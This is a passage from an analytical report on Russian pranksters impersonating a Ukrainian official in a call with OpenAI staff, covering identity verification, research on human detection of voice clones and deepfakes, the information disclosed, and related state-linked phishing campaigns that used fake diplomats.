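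With the invented numbers, somebody who counts each of the three participants as a separate confirmation will multiply the original odds by 1.5 three times. This gives odds of about 30 to 1, or a 3% chance of deception. That is less than half the true chance, which is still about 7% (odds of 13.5 to 1) because the two extra colleagues don't change the risk.

Strictly speaking, the three amounted to more than a single check, because Baker and Zier could also compare the voice with their memories of Umerov. But those two comparisons were hardly independent, because both women heard the same voice after the same introduction, with a blank screen. An imitation that fooled one would probably have fooled the other.

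The employees would have needed three separate routes to Umerov's office to get three independent checks. For example, Baker could have called the embassy, Crampton could have asked the Ministry of Digital Transformation, and Zier could have asked the colleague in Washington. Even then, the checks would have been independent only if nobody along the way had asked the official in San Francisco and repeated his answer.

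A larger group can also make it less likely that anyone checks. Crampton could have assumed that Baker, who knew the official, had confirmed the request, while Baker could have assumed that Crampton had done so before sending the invitation. The official might have been reassured that a large American company was offering Umerov three senior people. None of this is known to have happened, but it would explain how several careful people could all have left the check to someone else.

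### What the staff could reasonably believe

According to Вести.ru, the pranksters told RIA Novosti that OpenAI should start by investigating its own leaders, who are responsible for national security and still fall for such tricks. That criticism is too harsh, because much of what the three employees had been told was true.

OpenAI's cooperation with Ukraine was real. According to Главком, Baker herself helped present the Daybreak project for Ukraine, which OpenAI announced on 23 September. The call probably came after that, when she might have expected a senior Ukrainian to want to discuss the next step. If it came earlier, she was presumably already working on the project.

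If the pranksters' account is accurate, the introducer was genuine as well. He held a real post and wanted OpenAI's help for his country. Even a long background check on him would have found nothing wrong, because he had been deceived himself. Asking whether Ukraine would want such a meeting would not have exposed the deception either, because Ukraine would have wanted one.

Checking has drawbacks, too. Even the good independent check in the example turns away 45 of the 900 genuine officials, perhaps because an embassy is slow to reply or a visitor's own staff don't know about his plans. An intelligence chief may have good reasons not to tell his embassy everything. And a company that wants a closer relationship with a government will be reluctant to suggest that one of that government's most senior figures might be a fraud.

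These are reasons to check tactfully, and perhaps to try a second channel if the first produces no answer. They don't justify skipping the check when there were several weeks to do it. The official is probably more to blame than OpenAI's staff, since he was vouching for a member of his own government and was the first person who could have stopped the impostor. But OpenAI was hosting the meeting and did not have to rely on him.

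### The false chairman of the African Union Commission

The office of Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, made much the same mistake in 2023. On 1 November, Vovan and Lexus released a recording of Meloni talking to a man she took for the chairman of the African Union Commission, the union's executive body. In the call she spoke of growing fatigue with the war in Ukraine. Her office said the call took place on 18 September, when she was in close contact with African leaders around the UN General Assembly, and that an impostor had deceived her diplomatic adviser's staff. The adviser, Francesco Talò, resigned within days.

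His staff put the caller through to Meloni without establishing that the request came from the African Union. One enquiry to its headquarters in Addis Ababa, through Italy's embassy there, should have been enough to check this. The form of the request could also have been a warning. Later that September, after Meloni had taken the call, the African Union announced that somebody had been using false email addresses to arrange calls between its chairman and foreign leaders. It said that it requests such calls only by formal diplomatic note, through the embassies in Addis Ababa. A diplomatic office could have learned this procedure at any time.

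Meloni relied on her staff much as the OpenAI employees relied on the official in San Francisco. She too had a plausible subject and a trustworthy person who told her the caller was genuine. But Meloni's staff worked for her, and their job included confirming who was on the line, so it was clear who had to answer for the failure. The official owed OpenAI no such duty, and the company has not said whether anyone on its own staff was responsible for verifying foreign officials' identities before a meeting.

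## Why do experienced people fail to recognise an impostor?

Baker and Zier had both met the real Umerov, yet neither seems to notice on the published recording that someone else is speaking. Experiments suggest this was an ordinary mistake. Most people are poor at telling whether a voice belongs to a particular person, and they rarely try to do so in a meeting they have agreed to attend.

### Matching a voice to a person

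In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. They played pairs of short clips to 304 people, who judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The listeners did not know that some voices were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time.

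Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a larger test with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners accepted a clone as the real speaker in 59% of responses and a second genuine recording of the speaker in only 69%. Their doubts about clones offer little reassurance, because they also doubted the real person nearly a third of the time.

| What listeners compared with a real recording | Answered "same person", 2025 test (median listener) | Answered "same person", 2026 test (all responses) |
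| --- | --- | --- |
| Another real recording of the same speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A clone of the same speaker | 83% | 59% |
| A real recording of a different, broadly similar speaker | 11% | 26% |

The two tests probably produced different results because they used different kinds of recordings. The speakers in the 2025 test recorded all their clips for one research project, whereas Tang and Groh took their clips from interviews and podcasts, where the same person can sound different from one day to the next. The 2026 figures are therefore a better guide to what happens when somebody remembers a voice from a meeting and then hears it through a laptop.

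They also show that a familiar-sounding voice is weak evidence of who is calling. The likelihood ratio, which was 95 for the independent check in the earlier example, is 69/59, or about 1.2, when the alternative is a clone. If the odds that a caller is genuine start at 9 to 1, a voice that sounds right raises them only to about 10.5 to 1. When the alternative is a different real person who isn't imitating anyone, the ratio is 69/26, or about 2.7, and the odds rise to about 24 to 1. A practised mimic presumably falls between the two.

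Tang and Groh review earlier research which found that listeners do better with voices they know. In 78% of Tang and Groh's own trials, the listener did not correctly name the speaker. Baker and Zier had the advantage of having met Umerov, but nobody has said how often or how recently, and one or two meetings would not make his voice as familiar as a colleague's.

Umerov's accent may have made the impostor harder to recognise. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) found that listeners rated clones of accented speakers as less similar to the originals, perhaps because cloning alters some of the accent. A friend of Umerov's might notice the difference, but someone who barely knows him may remember little more than an Eastern European accent, which Kuznetsov and Stolyarov could presumably supply without software.

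People also struggle to tell whether a voice is synthetic. Barrington and colleagues tested another 300 listeners, who correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), listeners consistently tended to call clones human. Practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices, but the listeners still couldn't tell those voices from real ones.

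### Faces and video

*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people judged deepfakes correctly 55.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They scored 62% on audio and 57% on video. All three averages are too uncertain to rule out guessing. The range for audio runs from 38% to 83%, so the average is a poor guide to how well people would judge any particular voice clone. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies of still pictures in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* and found an accuracy of 56.1%, which was slightly but reliably better than chance.

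Some recent results for video are better. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people correctly identified 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes. But they were just as confident about the fakes as about the real videos, so they couldn't use their confidence to tell when they were wrong.

Even that level of accuracy would be nearly useless for screening calls. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 video callers are fake. People who performed as well as these participants would catch about 7 of the 10, but they would also suspect about 208 of the 990 genuine callers. Only about one suspicion in thirty would be right. Anyone who acted on those suspicions would offend many genuine callers and probably soon give up.

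A live deepfake should be easier to catch than a finished clip, because the software has to keep up with whatever the impostor does. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, say that criminals already use live deepfakes in video meetings, and propose to detect them by estimating where on the screen the apparent speaker is looking. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested automated checks that require the person on camera to respond to prompts, in a small trial with six volunteers and two live face-swap tools. Neither study measures how often a person in an ordinary meeting would notice a live fake. People may have some ability to do so, since *Is this real?* (2026) found that on deepfake videos they outperformed the detection algorithms it tested, although they were at chance on still images.

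None of this could have helped the OpenAI staff, of course, because the caller's camera was off.

### From the laboratory to a meeting

The people in these experiments had an easier task than Baker and Zier because their only job was to judge a voice or face. Barrington and colleagues point out that people in real situations may pay less attention and so be easier to fool. Somebody in a meeting is also following the argument, thinking of an answer and perhaps worrying about what her company allows her to say.

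Listeners in laboratory tests also hear the two voices almost together, two and a half seconds apart in Tang and Groh's test. Baker and Zier had to compare the caller's voice with their memory of Umerov's, and a colleague who had never heard Umerov would have had nothing to compare it with. A listener who doesn't know the real voice can at most notice that the caller sounds artificial or doesn't fit his supposed age or nationality.

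A video call can also hide the flaws in a cloned voice, because it compresses sound and sometimes drops it, and this gives the impostor an excuse for any flaws that remain. Listeners in the 2025 experiments often said that they had relied on background noise, but the researchers found no sign that it affected their accuracy.

A real conversation, however, gives the listener more clues. In a follow-up with 30 people, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. They suggest keeping a doubtful caller talking with open-ended questions. This is sensible advice against a clone, though the evidence is thin, and seventeen minutes should have been long enough to try it. But it would not expose a human mimic, whose speech is natural.

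### Why people do not ask

A listener who suspects nothing has no reason to test the caller, and suspicion is unusual. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truth without special aids. They were right 54% of the time, believing 61% of the true statements but recognising only 47% of the lies. People whose work involves detecting deception did no better than anyone else. Years at the Pentagon or the United Nations probably don't make someone a good judge of whether a stranger is lying, though they may teach a great deal about whom to see and what to tell them.

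Rank makes people less likely to question a request. Charles Hofling and colleagues showed this in *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966). An unknown caller who said he was a doctor told each of 22 hospital nurses to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the bottle of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade orders by telephone, but 21 of the nurses set out to obey before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to other nurses, nearly all said they would refuse.

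The result does not always hold. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and allowed them to talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Experience protected these nurses because they could recognise that the order itself was wrong. It could not protect the OpenAI staff in the same way, because their knowledge of Ukraine and defence would only have made the false Umerov's request more believable.

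Courtesy is another obstacle, because asking a guest to prove who he is implies that he may be lying. Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain studied a related discomfort in *Insinuation Anxiety* (2019). When an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less, but they also worried that turning it down would look like an accusation. The experiments did not involve spy chiefs or impostors, but the discomfort plausibly grows with the guest's importance and is worst once the call has begun.

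People are also less likely to act when they think someone else might. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear, through an intercom, what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the voice stopped, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. An unverified meeting request is much less alarming than a seizure, so these percentages don't apply to it, but people plausibly leave verification to one another in the same way. The effect would be stronger if each of the three employees took the others' presence as a sign that somebody had checked, when all of them depended on the same introduction.

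### What a phishing trial says about training

The obvious remedy after an incident like this is to train staff to be more suspicious. The best evidence on whether such training works comes from phishing, messages that trick people into giving up passwords, codes or account access. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees and compared those who had received training with those who had not.

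The training made very little difference. Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* reports a reduction of just 1.7%, the figure two of the researchers gave at a security conference. Mirian said in KPBS's *Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn’t work* (2025) that people who had just taken the hospital's annual security course were as likely to click as those who had taken it a year before.

The subject of the message mattered much more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on one that promised news about the hospital's vacation policy. The same workforce, with the same training, was far more likely to fall for a message it wanted to read. The pranksters' pretext was similarly appealing because OpenAI wanted a closer relationship with Ukraine.

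Interactive training did better. Employees who completed interactive lessons were less likely to fall for later messages, according to the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*, but the improvement was still not enough against modern attacks. Part of the improvement may not be due to the lessons, since people who finish them are probably more careful to begin with. Attempts to improve deepfake detection have had similarly modest results. In *As good as chance*, aids such as feedback and AI support were associated with an accuracy of 65%, and Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, describe the effects of such interventions as mixed.

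The trial used a mass email rather than a video call with a minister, so it does not show how OpenAI's staff would respond to a course on impostors. A call prepared over several weeks for three particular people would probably be harder to resist than a message sent to thousands. The trial does make it hard to defend a plan that depends on staff noticing something wrong. It did not test the alternative of teaching staff to make a specific check every time, whether or not they are suspicious.

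### The false Volkov and the false Kuleba

In spring 2021, a man posing as Navalny's aide Leonid Volkov spoke to politicians from the three Baltic states, Britain and Ukraine. The pranksters had already used Volkov's name on Amnesty International. The headline of LRT's *Imposter used deepfake to dupe Baltic MPs, impersonate Navalny associate* (2021) came from Žygimantas Pavilionis, who chaired the Lithuanian parliament's foreign affairs committee and believed that the impostor had used software to put Volkov's face over his own. Volkov himself thought that the face on the screen was a real image of him, and greeted "the era of deepfakes".

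The likeness was probably achieved with make-up rather than a deepfake. Vovan and Lexus told The Verge soon afterwards that they had used only make-up and careful camera angles. They may not be reliable witnesses, but the original claim of a deepfake had little behind it except the victims' impression that the likeness was too good to be anything else. The same doubt arose a year later, when someone posing as Vitali Klitschko held video calls with several European mayors. *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe* (Meyer, 2022) reported that it was unclear whether this had been a deepfake. These cases are a reason for caution about later claims, including Matulionis's belief that he heard a cloned voice, but they don't show that all such claims are wrong. Ukraine's military intelligence says it foiled a call to the head of the Turkish drone maker Baykar that used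 a deepfake of Denys Shmyhal, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine thwarts Russian pranksters’ “PM Shmyhal deep-fake” call with Baykar chief*, though this is also one side's account.

Pavilionis was more careful than his colleagues because of what the false Volkov asked for, not because of the face, which he saw only briefly before the camera went off. The impostor asked to attend a meeting of his committee, and Pavilionis refused. The impostor then asked him for an introduction to the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee. Pavilionis found this odd, asked for a detailed explanation by email, and did not forward it to the Americans. If the pranksters' story about San Francisco is true, the Ukrainian official there faced much the same choice in 2026 and made the introduction.

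Members of the Latvian, Estonian and Ukrainian committees met the false Volkov with his camera on. The Latvians and Estonians issued press releases about it. Rihards Kols, who chaired the Latvian committee, said that the man's brief appearance had seemed suspicious, but the deception became clear only after he began openly mocking the Ukrainians.

On 19 September 2024, after an email request, Senator Ben Cardin, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a Zoom call with a man he took for Dmytro Kuleba, who had stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister earlier that month. The Senate's security office later told staff that the man looked and sounded as Kuleba had in earlier encounters. But he began asking politically charged questions about the upcoming US election, and pressed Cardin to say whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russian territory. Cardin and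 his aides thought this was out of character and ended the call. They then contacted the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

The caller looked and sounded genuine to Cardin, but he was right to give more weight to the odd questions and to ask the State Department instead of relying on his own impression. Yet this kind of suspicion arises only if the impostor overplays his part, as the false Volkov also did with the Ukrainians. Pranksters have some reason to overplay, because an outrageous exchange makes a better video. A spy who wants a second meeting will ask only what the real official would ask. On the published recording, the false Umerov also kept mostly to such questions.

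### How much of this is due to AI?

AI makes impersonation easier. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 participants and found that fabricated speeches were harder to recognise with AI-generated audio than with a voice actor. Vovan and Lexus have spent years practising impersonation, but someone with no gift for mimicry can now cheaply buy a passable voice clone of almost any official who has given interviews. As live face swaps improve, seeing a caller on camera will become weaker evidence of his identity.

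But a clone supplies only the voice. The impostor still needs a plausible reason to call, a way to reach the right people and, ideally, somebody to vouch for him. Using the invented odds from earlier, the risk that an accepted voice is an impostor's rises roughly from 4% with an unrelated speaker to nearly 9% with a clone. The independent check would have cut the risk to about 0.1% in either case. AI therefore adds most to the risk where people rely on recognising one another, and very little where they verify identity another way.

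There is no public evidence that the pranksters used AI on the OpenAI call. Neither Wilkins nor the OpenAI statement that Biddle quotes mentions a synthetic voice. The pranksters themselves, in the RIA Novosti interview summarised by Вести.ru, credit the old skill of impersonation. Their account doesn't settle the question, because they had said in June that neural networks help them in their work, and they may prefer to be admired for their acting. A specialist could compare the caller's voice with recordings of Umerov, Kuznetsov and Stolyarov, though the compressed and possibly edited sound might not allow a firm answer. OpenAI has not said whether its inquiry included such a comparison.

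## What did the callers learn, and how much harm did it do?

The caller posing as Umerov heard where OpenAI hoped to take its work with Ukraine, how it reached the country's defence ministry, and what people at OpenAI disagreed about. No published account reports that OpenAI lost files, passwords or access to its models. The harm therefore depends on how much of the conversation a Russian listener did not already know, and on what effects its publication had.

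### What OpenAI and Ukraine had already announced

Much of the call concerned Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity. Such a programme gives vetted users AI capabilities the company withholds from the public. Vetting matters because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help someone repair them or break in.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* described Daybreak's two tiers, Blue and Red, on 11 August 2026. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue offers the company's mainstream models for common defensive work. Daybreak Red offers approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. One of these was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Security Testing* (Jungco, 2026) describes as a model for advanced vulnerability research and for testing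 exploits (working attacks that use a flaw). By early September, about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including defence organisations, were using Daybreak, and OpenAI said it intended to extend its subsidised access to partner countries within weeks.

On 23 September, OpenAI announced that it would work with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation to offer the government access to Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026), which draws on a BBC report, adds that the access was free and included a model called GPT-5.6 Sol. It also cites Jamie MacColl of RUSI, a British defence think tank, who said that large technology companies help Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence they get in return. Anyone who read the news that week could have learned what OpenAI was giving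 Ukraine, through which ministry, and roughly what it might hope to gain.

All this was public before the call only if the call took place after 23 September, which one exchange on the recording makes more likely. Baker comments on complaints about Elon Musk and problems with Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's SpaceX. *Журналист Боуз подобрал четыре эпитета Зеленскому после его обращения к Маску* (Koshelenko, 2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, reports that in mid-October an adviser to Zelensky said SpaceX had restricted Starlink for Ukraine's army. Zelensky publicly asked Musk to turn it back on, and Musk replied that the matter concerned Starshield, a system under US government control.

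If Baker was talking about that dispute, the call happened in mid-October or later. OpenAI had begun its inquiry "weeks" before 11 November, so the second half of October would be the best guess. However, Ukrainians had complained about Starlink before, so his remark isn't enough to date the call.

### What the caller heard

In the table, "apparently new" means that no earlier report of the item is known. Most entries are based on the pranksters' own highlights, which were translated into Russian.

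| Subject | What the caller heard | Public before the call? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daybreak Blue | Ukrainian specialists had already used it to find flaws, check fixes and repair the damage from attacks | The offer was public; that Ukraine was already using it is unclear |
| Daybreak Red | It could be Ukraine's next step | The tier was public; the plan for Ukraine was apparently new |
| Hardware keys | They could protect access to the model | Apparently new for Ukraine, though a common precaution |
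| Other state bodies | Agencies in charge of networks and critical infrastructure could join, and OpenAI might work more closely with the president's office | Apparently new |
| Civilian projects | Better Ukrainian-language models, medical technology, perhaps a presentation at the Munich Security Conference | Apparently new, and fairly harmless |
| Ukraine's defence ministry | OpenAI dealt with it mainly through a colleague in Washington | Apparently new |
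| The Pentagon | OpenAI was in talks with it about supplying Ukraine with AI tools | The company's own Pentagon contract was public; the talks are unclear |
| Offensive military use | Many people at OpenAI were reluctant | Unclear; such doubts are common in the industry, but the details were apparently new |
| Donald Trump | Baker found his conflict with Zelensky regrettable | Apparently new, but only an opinion |
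| Elon Musk | He dislikes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | Public for years |

According to Life.ru, Crampton described Daybreak Red as a more advanced model for "aggressive" testing of an organisation's own systems by red teams and penetration testers, whom the organisation authorises to attack it so that it can find weaknesses before an enemy does. Crampton was not offering Ukraine a way to attack Russia. Still, a model that can find a way into a Ukrainian power company's network could probably find a way into a Russian one, and Moscow would want to know that Ukraine might be getting it.

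This kind of technical news also goes out of date quickly. On 5 November, six days before the recording appeared, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a newer specialised model, which the company says it trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

Zier told the two Russian callers that access might be protected with hardware keys, small devices that a user must have to log in, so that a stolen password alone is not enough. In Life.ru's translation, she said this would make it much harder for the Russians to compromise the model. A good hardware key still works when an attacker knows about it, and any competent attacker would expect one. But she apparently spoke of the keys only as a possibility, which suggests they were not yet protecting Ukraine's access. That detail is more useful to an attacker, who might decide to try soon.

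The route to the defence ministry is probably the most useful item on the list. OpenAI's public partner was the digital ministry, which wanted to protect hospitals and power grids. Crampton revealed that the company also had a link to the defence ministry through the Washington colleague with a background in Delta, the Ukrainian military's system for sharing battlefield information. He gave no name in the published quotations, but few people at OpenAI can fit that description. According to Life.ru's second report on the recording, Baker said the relationship with the ministry was relatively new and that she would gladly discuss its needs in more detail.

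The reference to the Pentagon is harder to assess. OpenAI's work for the US military was well known. For example, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) had used documents from a lawsuit to show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Wilkins reports that the employees mentioned talks about supplying tools to Ukraine, but does not say what the tools were or how far the talks had got. It is also unclear whether OpenAI wanted the Pentagon's permission, its money or just its advice.

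The impostor asked directly about selling services for offensive use to Ukraine. Crampton, as quoted by Biddle, answered that OpenAI wanted "as deep a relationship as we possibly can with Ukraine", but that it might not get there straight away. He then spoke of the reluctance inside the company. In Wilkins's version, which was probably translated into Russian and back, Crampton added that "our task" was to explain to OpenAI's leaders how defence can shade into offence. If he said something like that, he was telling an outsider which side of an internal disagreement he was on, and that some of his bosses were on the other.

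The Intercept wrote in its summary of the story that the officials wanted to expand OpenAI's "offensive military AI". This is a fair inference from Crampton's answer to that question, but it is a stronger claim than his quoted words, in which he promised no particular tool or date.

### How ordinary conversation gives things away

Intelligence officers call this elicitation, which means drawing out useful information in what seems an ordinary conversation. A direct question about something sensitive may put the other person on guard, so an elicitor often offers a complaint, flattery or a mistake the other person will want to correct, and relies on them to reply out of politeness.

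According to Belkin, the impostor asked whether the quarrel between Trump and Zelensky might affect support for Ukraine. Baker called the situation regrettable and assured him that much of the US government and of OpenAI's staff strongly supported Ukraine. In the unsigned Ukrainian article of 12 November, she speaks instead of most Americans and OpenAI's researchers, so her exact claim is uncertain. On Starlink, she said that Musk was, to put it mildly, not fond of Altman, and that OpenAI therefore felt it was in the same boat as Ukraine.

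Those were kind things to say to an ally with a grievance, but they also told a supposed foreign intelligence chief what a senior employee thought of the American president, whose government was one of her company's most important customers. People talk more freely when a shared annoyance makes them feel they are among friends. It is unclear whether the pranksters planned to use this effect, because somebody who only wanted an entertaining clip would also have asked about Trump and Musk.

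An adversary can use these remarks even if none of them is secret. He can use a name, or a description that leads to one, to decide whom to approach. He can learn from an internal dispute who might slow a project down and which arguments to give them. If he knows about a planned safeguard, he knows which method of attack to avoid and perhaps how long he has before it stops working.

The details are worth more together. Suppose that someone wanted to deceive OpenAI again, this time as an officer from Ukraine's defence ministry. From the call he would know that the company's contact sits in Washington and used to work with Delta. He would also know that the relationship is new, so the two sides may not yet recognise each other's people, and that Baker is eager to hear what the ministry needs. He could build a decent pretext from that without learning a single classified fact. (What he might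 then ask for is a separate question.)

The information the callers gained works against Ukraine as well as OpenAI. The pranksters told RIA Novosti that Kyiv was trying by every possible means to get the most advanced American AI. Russia would have already assumed this, but the call let two Russians learn how an American supplier responds to such a request.

### An embarrassment or a free interview?

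On a mild view, the affair did little more than embarrass OpenAI. Its employees discussed cooperation that the company had prominently announced a few weeks earlier, offered some pleasant ideas about medicine and the Ukrainian language, and expressed opinions about Musk that are common in Washington.

This fits several rows of the table quite well, and it also fits the vagueness of the rest. The published quotations contain no delivery dates, no targets, no technical description of how Ukraine connects to Daybreak and no account of weaknesses Daybreak has found in Ukrainian networks. Wilkins's headline refers to "military secrets", but the article does not identify any, and it seems nobody else has either.

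The mild view doesn't account for the defence ministry contact, the possible move to Daybreak Red or the position of OpenAI's national security staff in an internal argument. The September announcement was about protecting civilian infrastructure, but the call was partly about what might come next. Baker described the existing work, in Life.ru's translation, as a kind of "pilot project" for a deeper partnership.

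A harsher view is that Russia got an interview about a wartime partner's plans. The two men were indeed able to ask follow-up questions, which a reader of press releases cannot do. They put the question about offensive AI to the people who handled it, and heard what those people wanted and what was holding them back. An intelligence service would normally have to recruit a source or intercept messages to learn that.

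But the harsher view overstates how definite the plans were. Most of what the employees said was conditional. They said Ukraine could move to Daybreak Red, other agencies could join, and a deeper relationship might take time. The harsher view also assumes that the Russian state learned something from the call before the rest of the world did, which nobody has shown.

Based on the published evidence, the call was closer to the free interview, but it was not very informative. A Russian analyst would have been glad to have the transcript but would probably have changed few plans because of it. The contact in Washington had the most reason to worry, since the call made that person easier to find.

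This estimate could be too low because the published recording may omit the most useful part of the conversation. The introducer's briefing may also have been more useful than the call. If that briefing exists, Ukraine lost a file, though OpenAI is not known to have lost any.

### What publication added

Vovan and Lexus posted the recording online, which did a different kind of damage than a spy keeping it secret would have done. Russian outlets could now use the company's own words to present the story that it was arming Ukraine.

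The claim that OpenAI was arming Ukraine with AI for free was older than the recording. Franz (2026) made it in *OpenAI бесплатно вооружает Украину ИИ*, published by the Russian site ANNA News on 24 September, the day after OpenAI's announcement. The headline called Daybreak a *взломщик*, a burglar or hacker. The recording seemed to give the claim three named and fairly senior witnesses.

Life.ru's first headline, on 11 November, kept fairly close to the quotations, describing a move "from defence to hacking tests". A week later RIA Novosti reported in its headline that the pranksters had learned of OpenAI's plans to expand military cooperation with Kyiv. That is partly true, because Baker offered to discuss the defence ministry's needs. But the headline leaves out the civilian projects and presents a wish, which some of the company opposed, as a plan.

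The story changed further as outlets shortened it. The pranksters told RIA Novosti that the Ukrainian official wanted frontier models and also AI technology for military use. RT's Russian service merged these requests into "frontier AI for military use". Readers of that version could not tell that Ukraine might want an advanced model for a non-military purpose, such as protecting a hospital.

The pranksters were more interested in the argument inside OpenAI. They said they were pleased with the conversation, especially because they had shown the company's internal disputes about giving Ukraine military AI. These disputes are hard to reconcile with the headlines, since a company that is still arguing about military AI has not settled on a plan to supply it.

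The callers had some reason to hope they could dampen the company's enthusiasm. Employees who dislike military work have now heard that a colleague in national security may see changing their leaders' minds as part of the job, and they could object more loudly. OpenAI might also become slower to talk to real Ukrainian officials, which would suit Moscow nearly as well as a formal refusal. But the affair might make some staff more sympathetic to Ukraine, because it showed them on a small scale what the country has to put up with.

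### Has the cooperation suffered?

No published account of the affair reports that OpenAI or Ukraine has suspended, delayed or reduced their work together. In its statement to The Intercept, OpenAI announced no change to the Daybreak agreement.

OpenAI has not retreated from allied defence work in general. On 17 November, six days after the recording came out, its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* described how the company gives NATO's communications agency access to advanced cybersecurity models through Daybreak. It put NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) a month. OpenAI would probably have waited longer to publish this if it had wanted to lower its profile after an embarrassing call about military AI.

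This is only indirect evidence about Ukraine, and a few weeks is a short time to see an effect. The call is most likely to affect OpenAI's decision on whether to offer Daybreak Red to Kyiv, which it had apparently not yet made when the call took place. If OpenAI decides against it, the company will have no reason to announce that, and outsiders may never learn whether the call influenced the decision.

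## How do spies and criminals use the same pretence?

By the time OpenAI's staff joined their call, hackers had been inviting people to online meetings with fake Ukrainian and European officials for about eighteen months. The hackers wanted each guest to give them access to an account while trying to join the meeting.

### Meetings with ambassadors

In March 2025, staff at human rights organisations who specialised in Ukraine began to receive Signal and WhatsApp messages from people posing as European diplomats. According to *Phishing for Codes*, a report published that April by the American cybersecurity company Volexity, the senders claimed to represent Ukraine's mission to the European Union, Romania's representation to the EU, and Bulgaria's delegation to NATO. Volexity thinks they probably posed as Polish officials too. They offered a meeting with an ambassador or another political figure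 to talk about Ukraine.

The hackers were in no hurry, and sometimes put the meeting off for several days, claiming the ambassador was busy. As the time approached, they sent the guest instructions and a link, and asked the guest to send back a code. The guest thought this was part of joining the call, but the code let the hackers into the guest's Microsoft 365 account, including email and other data.

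The link led to a genuine Microsoft login page, so even a careful check of the address would have found nothing wrong. Clicking it did no harm by itself, because the hackers also needed the code. People don't usually send codes to strangers, so the hackers first spent days getting to know their targets.

In April, a second group emailed people from a Ukrainian government account it had taken over, inviting them to a video conference on the prosecution of atrocity crimes. The hackers soon followed up on Signal or WhatsApp and mentioned the email, so Volexity believes they wrote only to people they could also reach by phone. The hackers got one victim to approve a login request, supposedly to open material for the conference, and then downloaded the victim's email.

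Like the official in San Francisco in the pranksters' story, the hijacked account was genuine but passed on a request from an impostor. Anyone who looked up the sender's address would have found that it belonged to the Ukrainian government, and anyone who replied to ask whether the invitation was real would probably have reached the hackers.

Volexity describes both groups as Russian, though it sometimes adds "suspected". The Record's *Beware of video call links* notes that the company linked them only to a similar scheme earlier in the year, not to any established Russian hacking group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Target Microsoft 365 Accounts with Device Code Phishing* reports that the people behind that scheme posed as US State Department staff, among others, and broke into the account of at least one Volexity customer. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions,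 also called the groups Russia-linked, but it was summarising Volexity's report, so this is not independent confirmation. The choice of targets fits a Russian intelligence service reasonably well, and no one has proposed another suspect.

### The State Department official who did not exist

On 22 May 2025, Keir Giles, a British expert on the Russian military and its information operations, received an email from someone claiming to be Claudie S. Weber of the US State Department. The email invited him to a consultation, a kind of invitation he often receives. *Same Sea, New Phish* (Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak, 2025), an investigation for the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, found no evidence that Weber exists.

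Weber wrote from a Gmail account, which might have made Giles suspicious, but she copied the message to four State Department addresses, including one in her own name. He could reasonably have assumed that one of these colleagues would object if something were wrong. The colleagues were probably invented too and, like the extra participants in the OpenAI call, added no evidence about who had asked for the meeting.

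The rest of the approach was equally careful. The emails arrived during working hours in Washington and were in fluent, slightly bland English, perhaps written with the help of a language model. When Giles said the proposed date might not suit him, Weber did not press him but suggested he register with the department's guest platform anyway, so that he could take part in future. To register, he had to create app-specific passwords and send them to her. These passwords let a mail program into an account without the usual second login step. When he had trouble, she passed on questions from her "IT team".

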